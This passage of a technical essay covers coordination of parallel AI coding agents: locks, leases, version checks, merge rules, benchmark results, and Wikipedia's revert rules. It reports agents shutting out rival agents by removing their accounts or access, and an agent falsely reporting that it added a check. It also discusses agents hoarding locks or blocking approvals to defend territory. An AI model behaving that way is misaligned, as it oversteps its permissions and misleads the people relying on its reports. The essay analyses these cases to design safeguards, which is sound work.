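Agents can also use permissions to defend territory. If the payments agent must approve every change to `settings.json`, it can hold up the search agent's work indefinitely by refusing or not answering. Wikipedia, which has long faced this danger, forbids its administrators to use their powers to advance their own side in a content dispute. When they fully protect a page to stop an edit war, this doesn't count as endorsing the current version.

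Wikipedia's software also once accidentally let ordinary editors lock pages. *Cascading protection* extends a page's protection to every template it displays. Until 2007, administrators could combine it with semi-protection, which lets established editors change the page. Those editors could then add any other page as if it were a template, and the software would fully protect that page too, which only administrators were supposed to be able to do. Wikipedia disabled the combination after users noticed the problem.

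An agent that can edit `CODEOWNERS` or grant permissions to its subagents has a similar opportunity, even if it is only trying to finish its task. The shop should therefore leave ownership rules to people or to a separate program, and send any request that an owner hasn't answered within, say, half an hour to a maintainer. The owner could still object to a change, but could no longer block it by not responding.

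## Locks, leases and version checks

Agents with permission to change the same file can still make conflicting changes, but a workspace can prevent this with locks or version checks. With a lock, an agent reserves the file before it starts work. With a version check, an agent can start without reserving the file, but the workspace rejects its write if what it read has since changed. Both methods come from databases, where an operation usually takes milliseconds. An AI agent may spend many minutes between reading a file and writing it, so a lock can keep other agents waiting longer and a rejected write can waste more work.

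### Reserving a file

With a lock, the shop's two changes to `settings.json` might go like this:

| Time | Payments agent | Search agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Locks the file, then reads it | |
| 10:05 | Is still testing | Asks for the lock and has to wait |
| 10:10 | Saves a timeout of 60 and releases the lock | |
| 10:11 | | Gets the lock, reads the file and sets the results to 10 |

Both changes survive, but the search agent loses six minutes. It has to read the file after getting the lock, because if it had read the file at 10:05, it could still have written back the old timeout of 30.

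An agent must be able to take a lock in a single step. If it checks for a lock and then creates one, another agent can create the lock between those two steps. The `mkdir` command avoids this because it checks for a folder and creates it in one step, and fails if the folder already exists. rulestack (2026), in *79 Claude Code subagents shared one git checkout with no worktrees*, reports that two `mkdir` locks were enough to queue the risky writes of 79 subagents over two hours.

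The lock also has to cover the whole job. Git locks its index, the list of changes that will go into the next commit, while a command is updating it, but releases the lock between `git add` and `git commit`, so another agent can add a file then. In *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, Mikhalev (2026) ran two writers on one index with a pause of 200 milliseconds, and all 333 commits contained the other writer's file. No commits did when each writer had its own worktree, and therefore its own index.

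Locks can be advisory or enforced. An advisory lock works only if everyone checks for it and obeys it. With an enforced lock, the workspace blocks writes from anyone but the holder. People mostly respect advisory locks because ignoring one annoys a colleague. An agent may ignore one because it never learned of the lock, or because the instruction to check for locks has dropped out of its context window.

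### Task locks in two coding projects

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project in which 16 agents used advisory locks to divide their work. Each agent had its own copy of the repository. Before starting a task, an agent created a text file such as `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt` and pushed it to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the later one to choose another. Teams copying this method should have each agent put its name in the file, because Git merges two identical new files without reporting a conflict.

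These locks reserved tasks rather than files, so agents working on different tasks still edited the same code. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. The project cost almost $20,000 and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel.

The locks stopped helping when the agents tried to compile the kernel. Compiling it was one huge task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. The agents then hit different bugs in different files.

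The company behind the code editor Cursor had a much worse experience with locks. Its agents chose their own tasks from a shared file and were supposed to lock it before updating it. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, some crashed while holding it, and others updated the file without taking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin's later *Towards self-driving codebases* adds that the agents didn't understand the significance of holding a lock and that more prompting didn't help.

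Cursor's agents all needed the same lock, while Carlini's agents had one lock per task and rarely had to wait for a particular lock. Cursor's agents also had to manage the lock themselves. A harness could take the lock before an agent's edit and release it afterwards, so that the agent couldn't forget to do either.

### Locks that expire

Even a harness can crash, and if the payments agent's machine fails at 10:03, an ordinary lock leaves `settings.json` unavailable until somebody removes the lock by hand. In Carlini's project, an agent accidentally ran a command that killed its own session. Doing this in the middle of a task would have left the agent's lock file behind.

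A lease is a lock that expires by itself. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed it for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. The holder can renew the lease, and anyone else who wants to change the file must get the holder's permission or wait until the lease runs out. If the holder crashes, others have to wait but lose no data. The paper recommends short terms, such as ten seconds, to keep that wait short.

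An agent can easily think for longer than ten seconds, and Carlini notes that Claude can't tell how much time has passed. The harness should therefore renew the lease every few seconds while the session is running. Renewal shows only that the session is running, so the lease also needs a limit on its total time. Otherwise, an agent stuck in an endless loop would keep it forever.

An agent whose lease has expired can still overwrite another agent's work. Suppose the payments agent's machine freezes at 10:03 and its lease runs out. The search agent takes over the file and changes it. At 10:08 the first machine recovers, and the payments agent saves its old copy as if it still held the lease. To prevent this, the server can give each lease a higher number than the last. If the payments agent held lease 41 and the search agent received lease 42, the server refuses any later write that carries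 41.

### Deadlock

Locks can also stop agents permanently. Suppose the payments agent locks `settings.json` and then needs `checkout.js`, while the search agent locks `checkout.js` and then needs `settings.json`. Each waits for the other to finish, so neither can continue.

One remedy is to make all agents lock files in the same order, such as alphabetically. Both agents would then ask for `checkout.js` first, and whichever got it could go on to lock `settings.json`. This works well when an agent knows at the start which files it needs, but coding agents often find out partway through the task. The alternative is to detect the deadlock, cancel one agent's work and let the other continue.

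Two agents can deadlock over a single file. Under the locking rules databases normally use, several agents can hold a read lock on a file at once, but an agent can write to it only when no other agent holds a lock. If both agents have read `settings.json` and still hold their read locks, neither can write until the other releases its lock. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoAgent* that this happens easily because agents read so much before they change anything. They paired tasks that were likely to interfere, in simulated offices and on a live server system. With locks, the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial on average and finished hardly any faster than if they had taken turns.

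### Checking at the end instead

Most of the time, nobody else wants the file, so waiting for a lock is wasted effort. In *Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (1981), H. T. Kung and John Robinson proposed doing without locks. Anyone may read at any time. A writer prepares its changes privately, and the system then checks whether they conflict with changes others have made in the meantime. If there is no conflict, the system saves the changes; otherwise, the writer starts again. Gribble and Fox's summary, *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, lists the paper's objections to locks, including that even those who only read must use them and that a lock may be needed only in the worst case.

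Suppose `settings.json` is at version 7 when the payments agent reads it at 10:00. The search agent edits it at 10:05, raising it to version 8. When the payments agent tries to save at 10:10, the workspace rejects the save because the agent's edit is based on version 7. The payments agent reads the file again, changes only the timeout and saves version 9. Because no agent holds a lock, none has to wait, a crashed agent can't block the others, and deadlock can't occur.

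The cost depends on how often the check fails. If an agent has read *n* files, each of which others change on average once every *m* minutes, and it works for *T* minutes, the chance that none of them has changed is roughly

*e*<sup>−*nT*/*m*</sup>

An agent that has read 30 files, each changed about once every ten hours, passes the version check 61% of the time after ten minutes and 37% of the time after twenty. If it had to start from scratch after every failure, the twenty-minute job would take nearly three attempts on average. A database operation that takes a millisecond would almost always pass. Version checks therefore fail more often when agents think longer and read more files, although both generally improve their work.

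Lyu and colleagues measured this cost in ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials each.

| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
| Locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Version checks with a full restart | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial, and 1.83 times the tokens |
| Notifying the agent, which repairs its work | 1.4 times | Agents misjudged a notice in 5% of trials |

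In one pair, one agent had to repair every service running a faulty version of its software, and the other had to copy one of those services for a trial release. The repair agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the copying agent made the copy before the repair. Both reported success, but the copy still had the faulty software. With locks, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and the copying agent had to start over. With version checks, the copying agent also had to start over, because it had looked at every service and the repairs had changed three of them.

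The system introduced in *CoAgent*, which has the same name, handles this case by sending the copying agent a notice that the original has changed. The agent then corrects one field and leaves the rest of its work alone. Notices alone could keep two agents correcting each other forever, so the system ranks agents at the start and sends notices only from higher-ranked agents to lower-ranked ones. It also needs a way to undo writes that arrive in the wrong order. The researchers chose tasks that conflict, so most teams would see less benefit.

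Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found that version checks added much less overhead. They increased token use by about 8% on one workload and had no clear effect on the others, while locks required up to 1.6 times the tokens with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most likely explanation is that Khan's agents read some values, generated one answer and saved it, so a failed check wasted one answer. In the restarts that Lyu and colleagues measured, an agent lost all its work on the task. The overhead of version checks therefore depends mainly on how much work an agent loses when a check fails.

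### How STORM checks every write

STORM, a system by Liu and colleagues, rejects individual writes rather than whole tasks. All agents work in the same folder. When an agent reads a file with the editing tool, STORM records the file's version in that agent's *read snapshot*. It accepts the agent's write only if every file in the snapshot is still at the recorded version, the condition used earlier to define a collision.

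A rejected agent learns what has changed. STORM returns the current contents of the file, the differences since the agent last read it, and a list of any other files the agent has read that are now out of date. For the payments agent, the result might look like this:

```
settings.json: you read version 7, it is now version 8
  -  "results_per_page": 20,
  +  "results_per_page": 10,
also changed since you read it: checkout.js (version 3, now 5)
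```

The agent can see that the change to the search results is unrelated to the timeout. It should look at `checkout.js` before trying again, but it can keep its reasoning and tests.

Before the rejected agent can retry its write, the search agent might change the file again and cause another rejection. Two agents could keep invalidating each other's writes indefinitely. STORM therefore gives the rejected agent a short reservation on the file, much like a lease. Agents wait for a reservation only after a real conflict, so most work involves no waiting.

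Liu and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark of 16 Python projects from which someone has removed the working code and left the tests. In the team setups, a manager agent divided the work among up to four others. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with total costs calculated from the published figures:

| Setup | Average share of tests passed per project | Share of all tests passed | Total cost |
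|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.4% | 20.7% | $66 |
| Shared folder, with written rules only | 65.4% | 24.0% | $185 |
| Separate worktrees, merged afterwards | 63.8% | 24.6% | $212 |
| STORM | 82.5% | 46.2% | $292 |
| STORM without explanatory comments | 70.9% | 26.6% | $213 |

STORM beat separate worktrees by 18.7 points, but the version check seems to account for less than half of that lead. Without agents' comments labeling code with its author and purpose, the lead shrank to 7.1 points (last row). One project going from complete failure to complete success moves the average by about six points, so the remaining lead could easily come from one or two projects.

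The comparison with a single agent also favors STORM, which spent more than four times as much. A fairer test would give the single agent the same $292, perhaps for several attempts.

With other models, the single agent had the higher average score per project, with 75.3% against STORM's 70.5% using Qwen 3.6 Plus, and 65.2% against 63.2% using DeepSeek V4 Pro. STORM still passed more tests overall, mostly because it did better on very large projects. With Qwen, for example, it passed 74% of the tests for the `babel` project, while the single agent passed under 4%. But on `jinja`, the single agent passed 99% and STORM passed none. Splitting up a job seems to help when the job is too big for one agent, but it can ruin a job that one agent could have finished.

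STORM's check covers the editing tool but can't stop an agent from changing a file with a shell command, although it detects the change afterwards. It also rejects edits to different functions in the same file, so a file that all the agents use becomes a bottleneck. A version check also depends on an accurate record of what each agent has read. *CoAgent* cites a measurement from *S-Bus* (2026), which reconstructs this record from web traffic. On a coding workload, 74% of the agents' reads never appeared in that traffic.

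### Why copies of one model collide

Locks and version checks work best when conflicts are rare, but conflicts are more common in teams of identical agents. When Anthropic had 30 agents build a game, 18 chose the same branch name. Thirty human programmers would probably start in different places and name things differently. Anthropic calls such agents "low variance". In a separate writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

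If option *i* attracts each agent with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, two agents choosing independently pick the same one with probability

Σ *p*<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>

If two agents choose independently among ten equally attractive tasks, the chance that they pick the same one is 10%. If one task attracts 60% of agents, about the share that chose the same branch name, and the other nine split the rest evenly, the chance rises to 38%. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

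Identical agents also tend to act at the same moment. In the dining philosophers problem, a puzzle about deadlock, five people sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs two forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can pick up a right one. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) had language models play the philosophers. The share of games that ended in deadlock ranged from 25% with GPT-5.2 to 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players that acted at random deadlocked in 13% of games, but with only 20 to 30 games per model, the difference from GPT-5.2 could be chance.

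These are older models, but the remedies don't require a clever model. Prompting half the players to start with the right fork eliminated Gemini's deadlocks, as did prompting everyone to vary their timing or allowing three rounds of discussion before each move. One round hardly helped, with deadlocks still at 87%, probably because players who all announce the same plan need another round to change it. Training doesn't necessarily help either. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), Qwen3-14B deadlocked in 87% to 90% of games both with and without reinforcement learning, and players could earn a high reward even if nobody ate.

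The same lack of variety can also cause problems when agents wait. Anthropic's agents flooded their job queue with 2.4 million requests, about 20,500 for each of the 117 accepted jobs. Agents would have no reason to keep sending requests if the queue showed each one its position and notified it when its turn came. If agents must retry, a program should pick a random delay for each of them, because agents that all wait exactly 30 seconds will collide again.

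It also helps to give agents different starting points, as Carlini did with the kernel. Cursor eventually had planning agents assign tasks to workers, each with its own copy of the repository. This system reached about 1,000 commits an hour, but Cursor had to tolerate a small rate of errors. When Cursor required every commit to be perfect, many agents tried to fix the same mistake and got in each other's way.

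### Can an agent use a lock to defend territory?

A lock lets its holder keep everyone else out, so a territorial agent could misuse it. If the payments agent finished editing its timeout at 10:10 but kept renewing its lock on `settings.json` all night, the search agent could not edit the file to change the search results. The payments agent would not need to delete or revert anything, and the log would show no rule violations.

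Researchers don't seem to have observed agents deliberately holding locks to keep others out. Cursor's agents kept locks for too long, but Lin blames forgetfulness and confusion. If anything, the agents were too timid, and they still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes after Cursor replaced the locks with version checks. Anthropic's migration agents did deliberately shut out rivals, by removing their accounts or access. In a workspace with enforced locks, they could have done this more simply by taking a lock and never releasing it.

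Each limit on locks closes one loophole and leaves another.

| Limit | What it prevents | What an agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The lock expires | Keeping a file by crashing or forgetting | Renew the lock forever |
| A maximum total time | Endless renewals | Release the lock and take it again at once |
| A queue, with the last holder at the back | Taking the lock straight back | Lock many other files as well |
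| A maximum number of locks per agent | Reserving the whole project | Have its subagents take more |
| Counting subagents' locks towards the maximum | Borrowing locks from subagents | Keep a few files busy, for a limited time |

With all five, an agent can calculate its maximum wait. If each lock lasts at most 15 minutes and three agents are ahead of it, it will have the file within 45 minutes. However, a legitimate job that needs an hour will lose its lock partway through. The harness could save the unfinished work on a branch and let the agent return to the queue, or a person could grant an extension.

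Version checks are harder to abuse, but an agent could still block all other agents' writes to a file by making a trivial change to it every minute. STORM's reservation counters this by letting the rejected agent write next. But an agent could try to collect reservations by sending writes it expects to fail, so reservations need a limit too.

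## Merging simultaneous edits

When two agents want to change the same file, locks and version checks make one of them wait or try again. A merge lets both finish, then combines their changes into one version and marks any places where it can't. The merged file may still be wrong, because a merge doesn't test whether the changes work together or whether either agent should have made them.

### Four rules for the same two edits

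Suppose the payments agent changes the timeout in `settings.json` from 30 to 60 while the search agent changes it from 30 to 5. No rule can satisfy both agents. The edits would be compatible if the search agent instead left the timeout alone and lowered `results_per_page` from 20 to 10.

The simplest rule is *last write wins*. If it applies to whole files, the later save erases the earlier one, even when the two edits are compatible.

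Git uses a *three-way merge*, which compares each branch with the version they both started from, called the base. Where only one branch differs from the base, Git takes that branch's text. Where both differ, it puts both versions in the file between special markers and stops so that someone can choose. For example, if a value is 30 in the base, 60 on one branch and 5 on the other, Git reports a conflict.

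It also reports a conflict for the compatible pair, because the two settings are on neighboring lines. *MergirafSemi* (2026) describes such false alarms in line-by-line merge tools. Structured merge tools avoid many of them by treating a file as a tree of named elements and reporting a conflict only when incompatible changes affect the same element. Such a tool could keep both the 60 and the 10.

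A reported conflict protects both edits only if whoever resolves it is careful. An agent can run `git merge -X ours`, which keeps the agent's version of every conflicting passage and discards the other version without showing it.

Clarence Ellis and Simon Gibbs introduced *operational transformation* in 1989 for documents that several people edit at once. Each edit is an instruction with a position. If characters are counted from zero, the timeout in `settings.json` starts at position 23 and the number of results at position 49. If the payments agent raised the timeout to 120, everything after it would move one character to the right. The software would therefore change the position of the search agent's edit to the number of results from 49 to 50 before applying it to the payments agent's copy.

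The method works less well when both agents replace the timeout. Each deletes "30", and then one inserts "60" and the other inserts "5" in the same place. The software deletes the old digits once, inserts both new numbers and orders them by a fixed rule. The timeout becomes 605 or 560. The file is still valid, so the shop may now wait about ten minutes for a bank to answer.

A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), which Marc Shapiro and colleagues defined formally in 2011, can give every character a permanent identity. Each edit then refers to neighboring characters instead of a numbered position, so copies can exchange edits in any order without a central server. If two agents insert different numbers in the same place, however, the merged text contains both, side by side. A CRDT can also store each setting as a separate named value, usually keeping only the last write to each.

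| Rule | Timeout to 60, results to 10 | Timeout to 60, timeout to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Last write wins, whole file | Loses one change silently | Loses one change silently |
| Three-way merge in Git | Reports a conflict | Reports a conflict |
| Operational transformation | Keeps both | 605 or 560, with no warning |
| CRDT for text | Keeps both | 605 or 560, with no warning |
| CRDT for named settings | Keeps both | Keeps 60 or 5 and loses the other silently |

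### Copies can agree on text nobody wanted

A CRDT guarantees *convergence*. Let *E*<sub>i</sub> be the set of edits that copy *i* has received and *S*<sub>i</sub> its contents. Every edit eventually reaches every copy, and for any two copies,

if *E*<sub>i</sub> = *E*<sub>j</sub>, then *S*<sub>i</sub> = *S*<sub>j</sub>

whatever order the edits arrived in. This is a strong promise about agreement and a weak one about content. Software that emptied every file after any edit would satisfy it too. Real CRDTs are designed to keep what people type, but the timeout of 605 is also a converged result.

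People who share a document can tolerate this because someone usually notices that the timeout has become 605 and fixes it, but an agent may already have moved on to another task.

Merge rules determine where edits go without checking whether anyone should have made them. Suppose the cleanup agent wrongly decides that nothing uses `log_level` and deletes the line. No other agent has changed that line, so Git accepts the deletion without a conflict. A CRDT would spread the deletion to every copy, just as it would an addition. The same would happen if an agent deleted a colleague's function to keep control of a file.

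Deletions can also leave stray text behind. Suppose another agent changes `old_theme` from "blue" to "green" while the cleanup agent deletes the whole line. Git reports a conflict. A text CRDT removes the characters that the cleanup agent saw but leaves the newly typed `green` by itself, so the file is no longer valid JSON.

CRDTs also depend on an accurate record of what each editor changed. A person's keystrokes provide one, but an agent may supply a whole file. If the payments agent read the settings before the search agent lowered the number of results from 20 to 10, the file it writes back still contains 20. Software that compares this file with the current text will record a deliberate change from 10 to 20 and send it to everyone. The software should instead compare the file with the version the agent read, which would show that the agent changed only the timeout.

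### When a clean merge breaks the code

Changes to different files can also clash. Suppose the shop's code has a function called `charge`, and two agents start from the same version of it:

```
// payments.js, before
function charge(orderId, amount) { ... }

// payments.js, on the payments agent's branch
function charge(orderId, currency, amount) { ... }

// gifts.js, on another agent's branch
charge(order.id, 25)
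```

A semantic conflict occurs when edits merge cleanly but don't work together. For example, one agent might add a currency parameter before the amount in the payment function `charge` and update every call it can find, while another agent builds a gift-card page on a branch where `charge` still takes two values. Each agent's tests pass, and Git merges the branches without reporting a conflict. The gift-card page then passes its amount, 25, as the currency and passes nothing for the amount.

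In some languages, the merged program would not compile, but in JavaScript the faulty call would run. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) therefore separates conflicts that stop the build from those in which the program builds but then behaves incorrectly.

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example of a conflict that no compiler would catch. One agent speeds up a price lookup by caching recent prices, and makes the existing update function clear the old price from the cache. Another agent adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. After the merge, a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, but the lookup still returns 100. Neither agent changed a function that the other called.

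The researchers count a test failure as interference only if the test passes with each change alone and fails with both. In their most realistic constructed tasks, a script altered one of 12 real functions in Django by renaming it, adding a required argument or changing what it returned. GPT-5.5, working from the old version, wrote code that used the function. Interference appeared in 105 of 108 runs, even though the changes merged cleanly.

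When the researchers instead looked for interference in 417 pairs of tasks from Django's own history, they found it in only one of 834 runs. People had reviewed and merged the original changes, and had probably removed any incompatibility. The rate of interference in unreviewed work by parallel agents is therefore still unknown.

Giving GPT-5.5 a short description of the other change prevented most of the damage, and 89 of the 108 runs succeeded. A program had generated the description from a finished change, so it was complete and correct. The study didn't test messages from agents halfway through their work, who might not yet know what they will change.

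In their first results, Xia and colleagues also mistook some faults that were in a change before the merge for interference, because they had run only one task's tests on each separate change but both tasks' tests on the merged code. To learn whether the merge caused a failure, a team should run the same tests on each branch and on the merged code.

### How often agents' pull requests conflict

In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tried merging 107,026 pull requests by five coding agents into their target projects. Git reported textual conflicts in 29,609 of them (27.7%), typically in two files each. Conflict rates ranged from 15% for GitHub Copilot to 32% for OpenAI's Codex, but the agents may have worked on different kinds of projects, so this doesn't show which one is more careful.

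The overall rate is probably too high to apply to agents' work in general. The researchers started with 932,791 pull requests and kept only those that nobody had merged, and people are presumably more likely to abandon a request that conflicts. If none of the excluded requests had conflicted, the rate would be about 3%. That is surely too low, because some authors will have resolved conflicts before merging, and Git doesn't record those conflicts.

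The study also has no comparable figures for human programmers and doesn't separate conflicts between two agents from conflicts between an agent and a person. The pull requests date from 2025 or earlier, so the study can't show whether 2026 models produce fewer conflicts.

The conflict rate rose with the size of the change, from about 10% for requests of around two lines to nearly 30% for those of around 25 lines, then leveled off at 32% to 33%. By this measure, splitting a 180-line change in half would hardly lower the conflict rate. Very small changes may have conflicted less often partly because they take less time to finish and review.

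### Pairs of agents that build related features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly studies conflicts between two agents. Its 652 tasks cover 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents on separate machines each add one feature to the same starting code. They can message each other but can't see each other's files. The features are compatible, but the researchers' own solutions conflict when merged in 77% of tasks. A pair succeeds if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

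Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. The study also included MiniMax-M2 and two Qwen models. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

Messages between agents reduced textual conflicts but didn't noticeably increase success. When the first turn included a plan, 29% of runs had conflicts, compared with 51% otherwise. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines successfully but failed because they never discussed which parameter values to use. In another case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and reported that it had, but the merged code didn't contain it. Its partner couldn't verify the claim because it had no access to the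 agent's branch.

According to the abstract of a later version of the paper by Khatua and colleagues, human pairs solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. The problem of dividing the work can therefore be solved.

With newer models, pairs sometimes perform almost as well as a single agent. In May, CooperBench (2026), the project that maintains the benchmark, published results for GPT-5.5. Pairs that could exchange code through Git passed 51% of tasks, close to the single agent's 56%. The January pairs couldn't exchange code, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the model. The harness also mattered. In a sample of about 50 tasks run with a different harness, GPT-5.5 scored 56% alone and 42% in pairs.

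Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, then judged 183 of the 652 tasks faulty or ambiguous. In one, a hidden test required the exact words "Editing failed", which the task description never mentioned. The researchers had an interest in the outcome, since removing these tasks raised their own system's score from 63% to 79%. But pairs of GPT-5.5 agents still did worse than a single agent, as the table shows. Claude Opus 4.6 lost half its successes when it worked in pairs.

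| Model and tasks | One agent builds both features | Two agents build one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all tasks | About 50% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5, all tasks | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5, without the 183 disputed tasks | 66% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks | 55% | 28% |

None of these results covers GPT-6 or Anthropic's latest models, so the gap may have closed since.

Only 13% of GPT-5.5's pairs produced two different sets of changes that merged cleanly, yet 51% passed, so many must have passed with a single version that already contained both features. In 32% of tasks, the two agents submitted identical code after copying from each other through Git. This can work well, but CooperBench warns that a pair sometimes ends up with only one of the features.

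The most successful arrangement in the May results made one agent responsible for the merge. That agent built its own feature, added its partner's, reran the tests and submitted the result. These teams passed 61% of tasks, or 62% without a formal messaging protocol, and beat the single agent even though their changes conflicted more often than those of ordinary pairs. An agent that knows what both features are for can resolve conflicts that a line-by-line merge can only report. The teams were slower than ordinary pairs, with a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds per task against 3 minutes 26 seconds.

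In Du and colleagues' system, pairs of agents with no permanent leader propose rules for reviewing and merging, and the software enforces the ones they adopt. With Opus 4.6, these pairs solved 28 of the 47 tasks, compared with 26 for one agent and 13 for ordinary pairs.

### Agents that edit one live copy

The alternative is to let agents see each other's edits as they happen. In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) had up to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents build small web interfaces in one shared document. He compared parallel with sequential work on six tasks, with 50 runs of each. Every parallel run converged. Parallel work took between 21% less time than sequential work, on a tic-tac-toe game, and 39% more, on a program that animates algorithms.

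In the slower tasks, the parallel agents also wrote much more code, up to 189% more. Pugachev argues that parallel work was still faster per character in five of the six tasks. This helps a user waiting for the program only if the additional code is useful. An automated grader gave the parallel code higher marks for performance but lower marks for quality.

The study is a weak source on semantic conflicts. It reports them in 5% to 10% of runs, based on 60 inspected runs, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures can't all describe the same thing. The study does confirm that converged code can contain duplicate declarations and mismatched types.

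*CodeCRDT* also shows why convergence is a poor substitute for a lock. To claim a piece of work, an agent writes its name beside it, waits 50 milliseconds and checks whether its name is still there. The proof that only one agent can win assumes the copies have converged by then. But the paper reports a median update delay of 50 milliseconds, and 5% of updates take more than 200 milliseconds. Two agents could therefore both see their own name and start the same work, even though the copies would later converge on one winner.

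Cho and Lee tested how much the CRDT itself contributes to *AgentRoom*. Agents in the system can also claim files, broadcast messages and check what others are doing. In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ten minutes to build a financial ledger of at least 15 files. Another copy of the model scored the code from 0 to 1.

| Setup | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work in sequence: requirements, design, code | 0.33 | 6 |
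| Two agents in separate folders; the later version of each file wins | 0.46 | 12 |
| One agent | 0.54 | 32 |
| Two agents in one live copy | 0.58 | 11 |
| The same, with instructions to collaborate | 0.59 | 7 |
| The same, with tools for claims and messages | 0.67 | 14 |

With only the live copy, two agents scored barely higher than one, although they used about twice the computing power. Most of the gain came with the tools for claims and messages, but the samples are too small to be sure how much each part added. Teams of two also did best, and average scores fell to 0.55 with three agents and 0.49 with four.

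The separate folders did badly because the last write won, with one agent's `server.ts` silently replacing the other's. A Git merge would at least have reported the conflict, so we can learn little about worktrees from this comparison.

*AgentRoom*'s clearest benefit was that agents abandoned fewer runs. Across four tasks, single agents abandoned 40 of 131 runs after writing little more than a stub, while pairs abandoned five of 94. These figures cover Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern in a handful of runs, and GPT-5.4-mini kept crashing. Newer models may give up less often when they work alone, in which case adding a second agent would help less.

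### Separate worktrees or one live copy?

Worktrees let each agent break its own copy of the code without stopping the others. A program is often unusable for a few minutes while someone rewrites a function. If agents share one copy, another agent that runs the tests during that time sees failures it didn't cause and may start repairing the unfinished code.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that this separation helped. A manager agent divided the work among several other agents, which either worked in separate worktrees or shared one folder with instructions to stay out of each other's way. The numbers are average scores in percent.

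| Benchmark | One agent | Shared folder with instructions | Worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite, which provides the file structure | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| PaperBench, which doesn't | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |

Worktrees helped most when the agents had to work out the file structure for themselves. Instructions to edit separate files are harder to follow if nobody knows in advance which files the project will need.

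Liu and colleagues argue against worktrees because agents in separate copies can't see each other's progress, so an incompatible decision may spread through many files before the merge reveals it. In a shared folder, the agent building the gift-card page could have noticed that `charge` now takes a currency. STORM beat worktrees with Sonnet 4.6, but an uncontrolled shared folder did only about as well as worktrees, so without controls, interference seems to roughly cancel the benefit of early awareness.

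Developers disagree in practice too. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 participants divided their code and tasks so that parallel agents wouldn't touch each other's work. One let the agents' work overlap and resolved the conflicts later, and another kept to a single branch because using several was too confusing.

For code, worktrees are probably the better default, mainly because Git reports textual conflicts and keeps both committed versions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), while a session is in a worktree, Claude Code also blocks its editing tools from changing the main folder, and blocks shell commands that it can't confirm will stay outside that folder. Worktrees still share Git's own data, and on most systems, a command the user permanently approves in one worktree is also approved in the others.

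A team can recover some of the early awareness that worktrees take away. The payments agent could announce the new form of `charge` as soon as it decides on it, like the messages in Xia and colleagues' experiment. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes planning the order of merges so that a change to a shared function goes in before the code that uses it. If the team merged the payments branch first, the agent on the gift-card page could update its own worktree from `main` and correct the call there. Testing each branch and then testing again after the merge, as the handbook advises, would give the team another chance to catch the error if a test makes a gift-card payment.

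A live copy makes more sense for notes, plans and other prose. A half-written paragraph doesn't stop other agents from working, and they benefit from seeing a changed plan before they act on the old one. Settings can also be shared live if the software stores each one as a named value and notifies an agent when another agent has replaced its choice. Without that notice, one agent could overwrite another's timeout without either knowing that they disagreed.

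## Ending repeated mutual reverts

Suppose a payments agent and a search agent disagree about whether the timeout in `settings.json` should be 60 seconds or 5, and each keeps restoring its own value. They are in a conflict loop, and no merge rule can decide which value is right. Wikipedia's editors have had such loops for more than two decades, and the site's main rule for stopping them doesn't require anyone to decide first who is right.

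### The three-revert rule

A single revert is an ordinary part of editing a wiki. Wikipedia encourages people to make changes boldly. Anyone who objects may revert a change, and the two editors should then discuss it. According to Wikipedia's edit warring policy, an edit war begins only when the disagreement becomes a series of back-and-forth reverts. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports, for example, that editors fought in 2026 over whether the Bollywood film *Dhurandhar: The Revenge* is propaganda. An editor who keeps restoring a preferred version is edit warring even if that version is better.

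The three-revert rule forbids an editor to make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours, so the fourth revert breaks it. The policy also specifies how to count:

- Any edit that undoes another editor's work counts, even if it undoes only part of it or each revert concerns different material.
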